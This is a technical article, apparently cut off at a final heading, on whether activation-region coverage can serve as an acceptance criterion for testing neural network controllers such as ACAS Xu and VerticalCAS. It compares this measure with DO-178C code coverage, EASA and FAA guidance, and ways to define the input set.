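# Activation coverage as an acceptance criterion for testing neural network controllers

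## Neural network controllers, activation patterns and test coverage

A neural network controller is a trained network with fixed weights that turns a measured or estimated state, such as the distance and bearing of another aircraft, into a command or an advisory. Before the controller goes into service, an authority has to decide whether it has been tested enough. For ordinary software, engineers answer part of that question by measuring coverage, which is the share of a fixed list of program elements, such as lines of code, that the tests exercised. Activation coverage applies the same idea to the on/off states of a network's neurons. One proposal is to use it as an acceptance criterion, a rule, set before the tests are run, for deciding when the evidence is sufficient. Under that rule, the authority would accept a test set once it had exercised enough of the network's on/off patterns and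 enough of the permitted inputs.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the research on checking such controllers uses ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that a standards group, RTCA SC-147, developed the system. Once a second, it picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict (do nothing), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The original design stores a score for every advisory in a large table, and the aircraft looks up the best one.

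Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a table with 120 million grid points and five scores at each. Even after a 180-fold reduction from the full table, it takes up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics hardware. They trained a network to reproduce the scores. A single network with about 600,000 parameters fitted into 2.4 megabytes and disagreed with the table about the best advisory in 2% of the grid states, but it took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. So they split the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Only one of the 45 runs at a time, which brought the running time back to that of the table.

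Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe the version that became a standard benchmark. Each of the 45 networks has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and five outputs, for a total of 13,305 weights and constants. Julian and colleagues instead report 45 neurons per layer, and they treat the highest score as the best advisory, where Katz and colleagues treat the lowest as best. The networks are a prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the ACAS Xu logic as a set of lookup tables, with neural networks as one compression method that researchers have explored.

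The networks did well in simulation. Julian and colleagues ran 10 million encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final networks, against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. They noted that simulating even millions of states cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state. Katz and colleagues made the same objection to an earlier campaign of 1.5 million simulated encounters. A network that does well on average could still give a terrible advisory on some small set of inputs.

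### Two meanings of "certified"

Writers on these systems use "certified" in two senses, one of which is that an authority has approved the system. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a step towards such approval, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace agreed on what evidence would show that a small neural network for recommending cruise levels complies with the rules. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, so the function has assurance level D, the least demanding level that still carries objectives (level A is the most demanding).

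In its other sense, "certified" means that someone has proved mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Katz and colleagues proved several such properties of the ACAS Xu networks. For example, they proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations with the intruder directly ahead.

Neither sense implies the other, so "approved" and "proved" are the safer words. A proof covers only the property that was specified, which may fall well short of safety. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the same networks in a loop with the moving aircraft instead of one decision at a time. They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly and an intruder that flies straight. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues,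 in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, write that networks of this kind "cannot be certified for use on aircraft" without exhaustive verification. That may well be right for collision avoidance, but it looks too strong as a general rule. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the submission with which Collins opened the cruise-level case consisted of a description of the network, its training data and process, and test results.

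### Activation patterns and regions

The ACAS Xu networks use the most common kind of neuron, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. Such a neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the function

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

When the sum $z$ is positive, the neuron is active and passes it on unchanged; otherwise the neuron is inactive and outputs zero. Some authors count $z = 0$ as active, but the output is zero either way. For a whole layer with weight matrix $W_i$ and constant vector $b_i$, the rule is $v_i = \text{ReLU}(W_i v_{i-1} + b_i)$, except that the output layer is a plain weighted sum.

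An activation pattern lists which neurons are active and which are inactive for a given input. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) represents it as a string of ones and zeros, one digit per hidden neuron. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern.

Regions matter because the network is very simple inside each of them. Fix a pattern, and every ReLU does one of two things throughout the region: it copies its sum or replaces it with zero. Let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron in layer $i$ and a 0 for each inactive one. Then

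$$v_i = D_i (W_i v_{i-1} + b_i),$$

and $D_i$ does not change as the input moves around the region. Each layer is now an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and a chain of affine maps is again affine. So the whole network collapses to $Ax + c$, with one matrix $A$ and one vector $c$ for the region.

The region is convex with flat sides because it is defined by linear inequalities. Whether a neuron in the first hidden layer is active depends on the sign of an affine function of the input, so fixing that sign gives a linear inequality. Once all the signs in that layer are fixed, the sums in the next layer are also affine in the input, so their signs give further linear inequalities, and so on to the last hidden layer. The network switches to a different formula only where some neuron's sum passes through zero.

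In theory, 300 neurons can produce $2^{300}$ activation patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that far fewer occur, before and throughout training.

### A controller small enough to check by hand

Take a controller with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and three hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.8).$$

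The command is $u = 0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2 + 10h_3$, and the safety requirement is that $u$ never exceeds 1.5.

Three neurons allow eight patterns, but only five occur. $h_3$ is active only when the inputs add up to more than 1.8. Since neither input can exceed 1, both must then be above 0.8, which makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ active as well. This rules out the three patterns in which $h_3$ is active but $h_1$ or $h_2$ is not.

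| Active neurons | Inputs in the region | Command $u$ | Upper limit of $u$ in the region | Share of the input square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | $x_1 \le 0$, $x_2 \le 0$ | $0$ | 0 | 25% |
| $h_1$ | $x_1 > 0$, $x_2 \le 0$ | $0.5x_1$ | 0.5 | 25% |
| $h_2$ | $x_1 \le 0$, $x_2 > 0$ | $0.5x_2$ | 0.5 | 25% |
| $h_1$, $h_2$ | both positive, sum at most 1.8 | $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 0.9 | 24.5% |
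| $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ | sum above 1.8 | $10.5x_1 + 10.5x_2 - 18$ | 3 | 0.5% |

The command reaches 3, twice the limit of 1.5, at the corner (1, 1), so the controller is unsafe. In the four large regions, the command never exceeds 0.9. In the small triangle at the corner, it climbs 21 times as steeply as in the neighboring region and exceeds the limit once the inputs sum to more than about 1.857. The command is over the limit in about half of the triangle.

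### Why covering the code is not enough

Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, define coverage as the extent to which a verification activity has satisfied its objectives. For program code, three versions matter here:

- Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that at least one test executes.
- Decision coverage requires every decision in the program, such as the test in an if-statement, to come out both true and false.
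- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) looks inside decisions that combine several conditions. In the definition of Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, the tests must show that each condition affects the outcome independently.

Sun, Huang and colleagues illustrate MC/DC in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". Its three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, but four well-chosen tests satisfy MC/DC. Two of these tests differ only in whether a > 3, and the decision's outcome changes. MC/DC is meant to reduce the number of tests in this way, and NASA's software handbook recommends it where running every combination is impractical. Aviation guidance requires it for level A software.

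These measures work on ordinary programs because a programmer has written the rules as branches, so if no test takes a branch, the rule it implements goes unchecked. The program that evaluates a neural network instead uses a few nested loops to multiply, add, and replace negative results with zero for each neuron in each layer. Suppose the last step uses the line "if z > 0" and the small controller runs once, at (0.5, 0.5). The three sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.8, so the decision is true twice and false once, and every statement runs. The decision has a single condition, so MC/DC is complete too. This one test achieves full coverage on all three measures, but it returns a harmless command of 0.5 and doesn't show how the controller behaves in the corner.

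The 45 ACAS Xu networks are a larger example of this. They share one architecture, so a single program can run all of them, and they differ only in a file of 13,305 numbers. Replacing the file changes the advisories but not the code or any coverage score measured on it.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, measured the effect on 15 networks for image recognition, driving and malware detection. Ten randomly picked inputs were enough to execute 100% of the lines of Python code for every network. The same ten inputs drove between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons above an output of 0.75. The neuron percentages depend on that threshold, which Pei and colleagues chose, but the 100% does not. Engineers in the aircraft industry have reached the same view. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a single test case can give full structural coverage of a network, and Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps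 for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, adds that such coverage cannot detect unintended behaviour. (Cofer is an author of both, so this is closer to one opinion than two.)

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) point out in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* that a neuron with a smooth activation function has no branch, so one test satisfies MC/DC. But if the programmer writes every ReLU as its own if-statement, the program has as many decisions as neurons, and they call MC/DC intractable in that case because the branching possibilities grow exponentially. This seems too strong, because it is the number of paths through the program that grows exponentially, and MC/DC does not require testing every path. With one condition per decision, it requires only that each neuron be active in some test and inactive in another, which for 300 neurons means 600 outcomes. Finding an input that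 switches a particular neuron can still be hard, and some neurons may never switch within the permitted inputs.

Even when tests can achieve full MC/DC of the written-out code, they can miss the fault. Two tests are enough for full MC/DC on the small controller: (−1, −1), where all three neurons are inactive, and (0.91, 0.91), where all three are active. The controller outputs commands of 0 and 1.11, and both tests pass.

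A natural alternative to measuring code coverage is to measure coverage of activations. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates, is the simplest such measure, and *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents it as the counterpart of statement coverage. Region coverage is the share of activation regions, among those that overlap the permitted input set, that contain at least one test. It fits the structure of a ReLU network much better, since each region has its own formula, which goes untested if no test falls in the region.

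A high score on such a measure does not by itself justify accepting the controller. On the small example, four tests, one in each large region, give a region coverage of 80%, and all four pass. A fifth test at either (1, 1) or (0.91, 0.91) raises the score to 100%, but only the test at (1, 1) exposes the fault. With the test at (0.91, 0.91), the unsafe controller passes all five tests.

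## What certification authorities ask of test sets

In conventional aviation software, the value of a coverage score depends on how engineers chose the tests and on what they do about the code that the tests missed. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, governs both. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it as the definitive means of compliance for the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

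### What structural coverage is for

Under DO-178C, engineers write requirements, derive tests from them, and then measure structural coverage, which is the extent to which those tests executed the code. They do this to find code that the tests did not reach, because it may do something nobody asked for. The required type of coverage depends on the assurance level: MC/DC at level A, decision coverage at level B, statement coverage at level C, and none at level D.

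Engineers can't close a gap just by feeding in whatever input happens to reach the missed line. They have to explain the gap, and there are four usual explanations:

- A test is missing. A requirement covers the code, but no test exercised it, so the engineers write one.
- A requirement is missing. The code does something necessary that nobody wrote down, so the engineers add the requirement and then test it.
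- The code is dead. It is left over from a mistake, serves no requirement and can never run, so the engineers remove it.
- The code is deactivated. The engineers left it in on purpose, perhaps for another version of the aircraft, and have to show that it cannot run by accident in this one.

Most of the benefit comes from investigating why coverage is incomplete. A score of 97% is a reason to examine the remaining 3%, and each of the four explanations leads to a different repair.

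### Explaining an untested activation region

An untested activation region is harder to explain, because training produced it and it traces to no requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard for machine learning in aviation. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the general problem: a machine develops the low-level design, and engineers cannot trace that design directly to functional needs.

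Suppose the small controller from the previous section has one test in each of its four large regions and none in the corner triangle. The obvious explanation for the gap is a missing test, because the requirement that the command never exceed 1.5 applies to every input in the square. The same explanation would fit any untested region, so it doesn't show why the triangle exists. It also doesn't help the engineers decide where in the triangle to put the new test, and a test would pass in about half of it because that part is safe.

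A requirement could be missing. When a programmer writes a branch, its condition usually hints at what the programmer had in mind, but the formula in the triangle, $10.5x_1 + 10.5x_2 - 18$, gives no such hint. The engineers could adopt the formula as a requirement, but it would only restate what the network already does, so every test of it would pass. For the ACAS Xu networks, a tester can compare the output with the original table, which gives an expected score at each of its grid points, but the table doesn't explain why the network switches formulas where it does.

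The dead-code explanation doesn't apply well to neural networks. Patterns that no permitted input can produce don't create a coverage gap, since region coverage excludes them from the total. If permitted inputs reach a region, the engineers can't simply remove it. Deleting $h_3$ happens to fix the small controller, because its command would then never exceed 1. But in a network with 300 neurons, each neuron usually affects the output in many regions, so deleting one to remove a bad region would also change good ones.

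Deactivated code has a closer equivalent in a region that lies entirely outside the input set. If the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the network is meant to work, limited $x_1 + x_2$ to at most 1.8, the triangle would no longer need to be covered. The engineers would then have to show that larger sums cannot reach the network, for example by placing a check in front of it. This argument is useful, but it depends on the boundary of the input set and needs no activation measurement.

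Nearly every gap in region coverage will be diagnosed as a missing test. An applicant can still use the score to find places that the tests never reached, but it doesn't lead to the kind of investigation that makes structural coverage useful for ordinary code.

### EASA's objectives

EASA sets out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper, Issue 02 of which was published in March 2024. The paper is not binding. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives for applicants until formal rules exist. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work in a team with one (Level 2). Each objective states what the applicant should do, and many are followed by an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's current idea of what would satisfy the objective. Most of what EASA has written about coverage is in the means of compliance rather than in the objectives themselves.

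EASA applies some of the objectives to the trained model and others to the "AI/ML constituent", which is the model together with the data processing it needs to run. These are the ones that bear most directly on coverage:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | What the anticipated means of compliance adds about coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DM-07 | Verify the data throughout the data management process | Review whether the data sets are complete with respect to the requirements and the ODD |
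| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD and the data sets for training, validation and verification are appropriate | Check that the test data cover the whole ODD, with the necessary completeness and representativeness |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model over the whole ODD | Include nominal cases, singular points, and edge and corner cases, with disturbances such as sensor noise |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification of the trained model is complete | Check coverage of the requirements, performance over all pairs of ODD parameters, and stability over the whole ODD |
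| IMP-12 | Confirm that verification of the constituent is complete | Check coverage of the requirements, and performance over all pairs of ODD parameters |

Only LM-12 includes coverage of the ODD in the objective itself. None of EASA's verification objectives mentions neurons, activation patterns or structural coverage of the model.

EASA groups DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12 under a step it calls "verification of verification", which it says supports confidence in the absence of unintended behaviour. For ordinary code, structural coverage is used to support that confidence. For a trained model, EASA in effect relies on coverage of the inputs instead, supplemented by separate objectives on explaining how the model works. Structural coverage still applies to the software that runs the network, because under objective IMP-05 EASA expects developers to follow the usual software guidance. But a single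 test can be enough to cover that code, as it was for the small controller.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, interpret these objectives as requiring data to span the ODD and follow the distribution prescribed for it. They point out that the guidance does not specify how to quantify either property. EASA writes of "the necessary level" of completeness but gives no number. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA requires evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps. This seems stronger than the wording of the objectives, and "requires" is too strong for an EASA document that the agency itself does not treat as definitive guidance. EASA expects data completeness to be assessed case by case, which usually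 requires extensive expert judgement.

### What covering all pairs can miss

EASA does not define "coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" in these objectives. Stefani and colleagues read it as pairwise combinatorial coverage. For this, the tester usually divides each parameter's range into intervals and includes at least one test for every combination of intervals from any two parameters.

Pairwise coverage requires far fewer tests than covering every combination of all the parameters. If the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network are the ODD parameters, there are ten pairs. With ten intervals per input, each pair has 100 combinations, for a total of 1,000. Each test covers one combination from every pair, so in principle about 100 tests could be enough, whereas the full five-dimensional grid has 100,000 cells. However, a test set that covers every pair can still miss a fault that appears only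 when three inputs are in particular intervals.

Full pair coverage can miss the fault even in the small controller, where covering the only pair of inputs means covering the whole grid. If we divide each input into ten intervals of width 0.2 and place one test at random in each of the 100 cells, pair coverage is 100%. The triangle lies inside the cell where both inputs exceed 0.8 and takes up exactly half of it. So there is a 50% chance that no test lands in the triangle, which would leave region coverage at 80%. The unsafe inputs fill only about a quarter of the cell, so the tests miss the fault about three times in four.

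One way EASA suggests to check whether data are complete is to divide the input space into hypercubes and count the data points in each. A finer grid would help, but EASA leaves the applicant to choose the number of subdivisions based on the granularity each parameter needs. The procedure does not account for where the network changes its formula, which is information that activation regions could add.

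### Stability, and a possible use for activation regions

LM-12 looks like the most natural place for that information. Under this objective, the tester disturbs the input slightly, as sensor noise would, and checks how much the output changes.

Consider the test at (0.91, 0.91), which achieved full region coverage without exposing the fault. The command there is 1.11, which is within the limit. But if a sensor error raises both inputs by 0.05, the command jumps to 2.16. In the neighboring region, an error of the same size changes the command by only 0.05. A stability test at this point would therefore have caught the fault, provided that errors of 0.05 are realistic for the sensors. (EASA asks that the perturbations be representative of the ODD.)

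Since the output is an affine function of the input within an activation region, its slope is constant there, and a tester can compute it from any one input in the region. One test per region is therefore considerably more informative about stability than about the command itself. The slope alone does not show that the command stays within its limit. An applicant could reasonably offer region coverage as supporting evidence under LM-12, although EASA doesn't ask for it.

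Activation coverage could also have a place under LM-13, the objective on robustness in adverse conditions. EASA expects some tests under this objective to be "adversarial", which it explains as cases that are not based on the requirements but may affect the expected behaviour. An input chosen because it reaches an untested region could perhaps qualify, whereas under DO-178C tests start from requirements. EASA also calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but writes that they appear to be limited to local evaluations. That looks too pessimistic for small networks, because Katz and colleagues had already proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks over large sets of encounters in 2017.

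### Why one test set may not be enough

EASA also expects the applicant's test data to be representative, so the data should be an independent sample from the right distribution over the input space. This conflicts with testing for coverage, in which the tester searches for inputs in unvisited regions. The corner triangle covers 0.5% of the input square, so if operation spreads inputs evenly over the square, a representative set of 200 tests should have about one there. A test set with 50 inputs in the triangle might be much better at finding the fault, but its average error would no longer be a fair estimate of the error in service.

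EASA also asks for quantifiable bounds on how far performance in operation could differ from performance during development (LM-04), and then for a check of those bounds on the test set (LM-14). It notes that for neural networks, bounds from learning theory are often too loose to use unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. Its alternative is to calculate bounds from the test data, which requires a large test set and normally assumes random sampling. Targeted tests don't meet that assumption, so the simplest solution is probably to keep two test sets, a random one for estimating performance and a targeted one for covering cases that the random tests missed.

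For safety-related applications, EASA expects the test set to share no data points with the training and validation sets. It prefers real data, supplemented by synthetic data where appropriate, but allows the test data for a surrogate model to come entirely from the existing high-fidelity model it approximates. The ACAS Xu networks, which approximate a table, seem to fit this exception.

EASA warns that developers may have to create a new independent test set if testing reveals a weakness and they change the data or training settings in response. Retraining also changes the weights, which moves the boundaries between regions, so the old activation coverage score no longer describes the new network. The tester has to recompute it even if the test inputs stay the same.

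### The European rules still in preparation

EASA is now turning the concept paper into regulation. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents the proposal as its response to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and prepares for requirements at Levels 1 and 2. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

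In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, along with symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which operate with little or no human involvement. The ACAS Xu networks were trained by supervised learning, from a table of correct scores, but developers train many other controllers by reinforcement learning and have no table of right answers to test them against. A collision avoidance system that steers an unmanned aircraft by itself would probably count as Level 3.

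The new issue appears to keep the emphasis on operating conditions. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about its opening chapters, reports that EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system and treats the ODD as a "proxy" for the traceability that such systems lack. On that view, engineers who cannot trace an output to a written rule can at least show that it occurred within the declared conditions. This is a sensible way to set the scope of the evidence but a weak substitute for tracing. The small controller's worst command, which nobody had a reason to want, occurs at (1, 1), well within the declared conditions.

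Neither document seems to have changed the questions that EASA asks first. EASA's paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) lists questions for early discussions with applicants. The authorities might ask whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, whether the data sets are representative, and how the applicant verified performance, generalisation and robustness. None of the questions is about how much of the network the tests activated. Stefani and colleagues, who published in August but worked from the guidance for Levels 1 and 2, still described the practical demonstration of sufficient ODD coverage as "largely unresolved".

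### ED-324 and its limit at level C

Applicants will also need an industry standard to work to. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, its American partner, has been working on one since 2019. EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. The two bodies planned to publish in June 2026, after an SAE ballot, which drew about 1,800 comments, and a public consultation. They missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A review of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

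In the August 2025 draft, the first edition applies only to supervised learning models that do not change after deployment. It covers nothing above level C (or the corresponding levels for air traffic systems), so developers can't use the standard if the safety assessment calls for a higher level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not yet agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA will not initially accept machine learning at those levels.

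This limit affects how much weight to put on comparisons with MC/DC. Several proposed activation measures borrow from MC/DC, the strictest form of structural coverage, which DO-178C requires only at level A. The new standard will not reach that level, and at level C DO-178C requires only statement coverage for ordinary code. MC/DC is therefore required only for applications in which neither the committee nor EASA has yet agreed to accept a neural network. Collision avoidance could well be among them, since the assurance level depends on how severe a failure would be.

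The committee leans towards performance. SAE International and EUROCAE write that safety in machine learning "is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That may be adequate at levels C and D, where the consequences of a failure are limited. It is questionable for more critical functions, because good average performance can hide a small unsafe region.

### The FAA and the Collins network

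The FAA has started with individual applications. When a project raises a question that existing rules do not settle, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method for showing compliance in that case and record it in an Issue Paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has doubts about ED-324 because it concentrates on the development process, while the FAA wants more emphasis on evaluating the finished model.

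They also report six characteristics that the FAA has described to industry: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and data completeness. Applicants would write requirements based on these characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. Data completeness is the closest to a coverage criterion, but it concerns the data used for modelling, which have to cover the valid input values to define the intended behaviour. An applicant could satisfy this with a thorough training set even if the test set covered few of those values.

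Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA defines intended behaviour as whatever the model outputs for inputs inside the ODD, and unintended behaviour as whatever it outputs for inputs outside. This definition is odd for testing because it makes the small controller's command of 3 at the corner intended. The fault would have to show up under another characteristic. Sensitivity, the change in the output when the input changes slightly, is a good candidate because the command is so steep at the corner. Expected error might not reveal the fault, since it is a statistical measure and the unsafe inputs make up only about 0.26% of the square.

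The Collins cruise-level network is the main example of this approach. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The approved Issue Paper, project SP06883WI-Q, applies to several of the FAA's technical standards for equipment. Collins's opening submission set out the conditions in which the network would operate. The FAA did not relax its assurance requirements for the network, even though it is only one component of a larger software system.

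This is real progress, but it has little bearing on activation coverage. The network has assurance level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage even of ordinary code, so the FAA had no such requirement to replace. The case shows that a small advisory network can get through the existing process when a pilot is free to ignore its advice. Whether the FAA would want some measure of internal coverage at level C or above remains open. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends developing new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, which suggests that the wider problem is also unsettled.

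### Road vehicles, and a standard that names neuron coverage

For road vehicles, the main document on AI safety is ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) counts among the emerging standards for autonomous systems. It supplements ISO 26262, the established standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. ISO 26262 treats ordinary software much as DO-178C does. It recommends statement, branch and MC/DC coverage more or less strongly depending on the risk, and gives MC/DC its strongest recommendation only at the highest of its four integrity levels. These measures have the same weakness for the code that runs a neural network in a car as in an aircraft.

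ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), a set of guidelines for testing AI-based systems, describes neuron coverage and related measures from the research literature, such as the proportion of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold. But it is a technical report, a type of ISO document that provides information and contains no requirements. A developer can cite it to show that neuron coverage is a recognised measure. To use neuron coverage as an acceptance criterion, the developer would still have to convince the authority that the measure and the chosen passing score are relevant to safety.

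## Stating the input set and measuring how well tests fill it

EASA expects tests to cover the whole ODD, but an ODD is normally a table of conditions for people to read. Before measuring coverage, the tester has to turn that table into an input set, a set of network inputs with a definite rule for deciding whether a given input belongs. The choice of input set can change the coverage score as much as the choice of tests can.

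VerticalCAS is a useful example because several groups have published input ranges for it. Julian and Kochenderfer introduced it in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) as an open-source system inspired by an early version of ACAS Xa, the ACAS X variant for large manned aircraft. Once a second, it picks one of nine advisories, ranging from "clear of conflict" to climbing or descending at 2,500 feet per minute or more. The choice depends on five variables: the intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship), the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory.

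### From an ODD table to a box of ranges

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, derived an ODD for a VerticalCAS network from the operating conditions of the surrounding system. They started with conditions such as class C airspace and altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, then kept or converted those that matter to the network. They dropped absolute altitude because the network receives only the difference in altitude between the aircraft. They limited that difference to 10,000 feet either way, the distance two aircraft can close in 60 seconds if each flies at the maximum vertical rate of 5,000 feet per minute.

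Some conditions in this ODD are not network inputs: the pilot reacts instantly, GPS has no error, and the ownship can climb or descend at 2,000 feet per minute or more. (The strongest advisories call for 2,500, so the ODD includes aircraft that may be unable to follow them.) These conditions can't be checked from the network's inputs, so an input can belong to the input set even though the encounter that produced it is outside the ODD.

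The ranges that remain form a box. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their table cannot express a condition that links several parameters, so the format leaves little alternative. Other groups have used different boxes for the same system. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, kept the original ranges, while *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* measured coverage on a much smaller box.

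| Source | Relative altitude | Vertical rates | Time to loss of separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Julian and Kochenderfer; Christensen and colleagues | ±8,000 ft | ±6,000 ft/min | 0–40 s |
| *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage* | ±1,500 ft | ±3,200 ft/min | 0–60 s |
| Werner and colleagues | ±10,000 ft | ±5,000 ft/min | 0–60 s |

The smallest box has about 6% of the volume of the largest, so a test set could score 100% on it and leave 94% of Werner and colleagues' ranges untested. A third of the smallest box also lies beyond 40 seconds, where the original table has no scores to compare with the network's.

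### Choosing a boundary

A box is the simplest of at least five ways to define the input set, and each can go wrong in both directions.

| Input set | How to decide membership | What it can wrongly include | What it can wrongly exclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box of ranges | Compare each input with its limits | Combinations that cannot occur | Real values beyond a limit that is too tight |
| Polytope: a box cut down by further linear constraints | Check every inequality | Combinations that only a nonlinear condition would rule out | Real states, if a physical assumption is wrong |
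| Convex hull of recorded data | Check whether the input is a weighted average of data points | Gaps between clusters of data | Anything more extreme than the data |
| Density threshold | Estimate how densely the data lie around the input and apply a cut-off | Impossible states close to common ones | Rare states |
| States the closed loop can reach | Compute or simulate where the controller and the aircraft can go | States that enter through approximations in the calculation | States that arise when the real system departs from the model |

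The small VerticalCAS box includes an intruder 1,500 feet above the ownship with one second left. If the intruder flies level and the ownship climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, the gap can shrink by only 53 feet in that second, so no conflict is possible. A near mid-air collision requires vertical separation under 100 feet, so the tester can drop every state in which the relative altitude exceeds $100 + 53.3\tau$ feet, where $\tau$ is the time left in seconds. This adds two linear inequalities, one for an intruder above and one for an intruder below, which turn the box into a polytope.

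The polytope assumes that the intruder flies level. With ten seconds left, it limits vertical separation to 633 feet. If the intruder can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, a conflict is possible from 1,167 feet, so the polytope excludes encounters that could end in a collision.

A convex hull of the recorded data requires no physical model, but it includes the gaps between data points. Suppose the data include one encounter with the intruder 1,500 feet above a level ownship, and another with the intruder 100 feet below an ownship descending at 3,200 feet per minute. The midpoint between them is an encounter with the intruder 700 feet above and the ownship descending at 1,600 feet per minute. The hull includes this encounter, although the aircraft are moving apart and it resembles neither recorded encounter. The hull also leaves out extremes that are missing from the data. For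 the small controller from the first section, the worst input, (1, 1), lies outside the hull unless the data contain that exact point.

A density threshold is riskier for a collision avoidance system, because near-collisions are rare in ordinary traffic. A threshold that removes rare states could remove the encounters the system is meant to handle. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage* allows filters based on likelihood only if the certification authority accepts them, which seems right.

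Reachable states usually match the controller's real inputs most closely, and they can be a small part of the box. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, trained a network to imitate a predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead with a model of the system and carries out only the first step. In their main example, a chemical reactor with four concentrations as inputs, they laid 194,481 grid points over the permitted box and kept 60,626 (31%) for their estimate of the set in which the original controller can keep the reactor within its limits. However, such a set depends on the controller. Retraining that changes the network's outputs may also change which states are reachable, so the tester has to compute the set again.

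Whichever definition the tester chooses, membership in the input set shows only that a test is relevant. A million copies of one valid input are all relevant tests, but they cover almost none of the set. Measuring how well a test set fills the input set is a separate and harder problem. In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried a range of methods for assessing data completeness, including on ACAS Xu data. They found it difficult to get direct, quantifiable information from any of the methods, and all of them still required expert analysis.

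### The VerticalCAS grid

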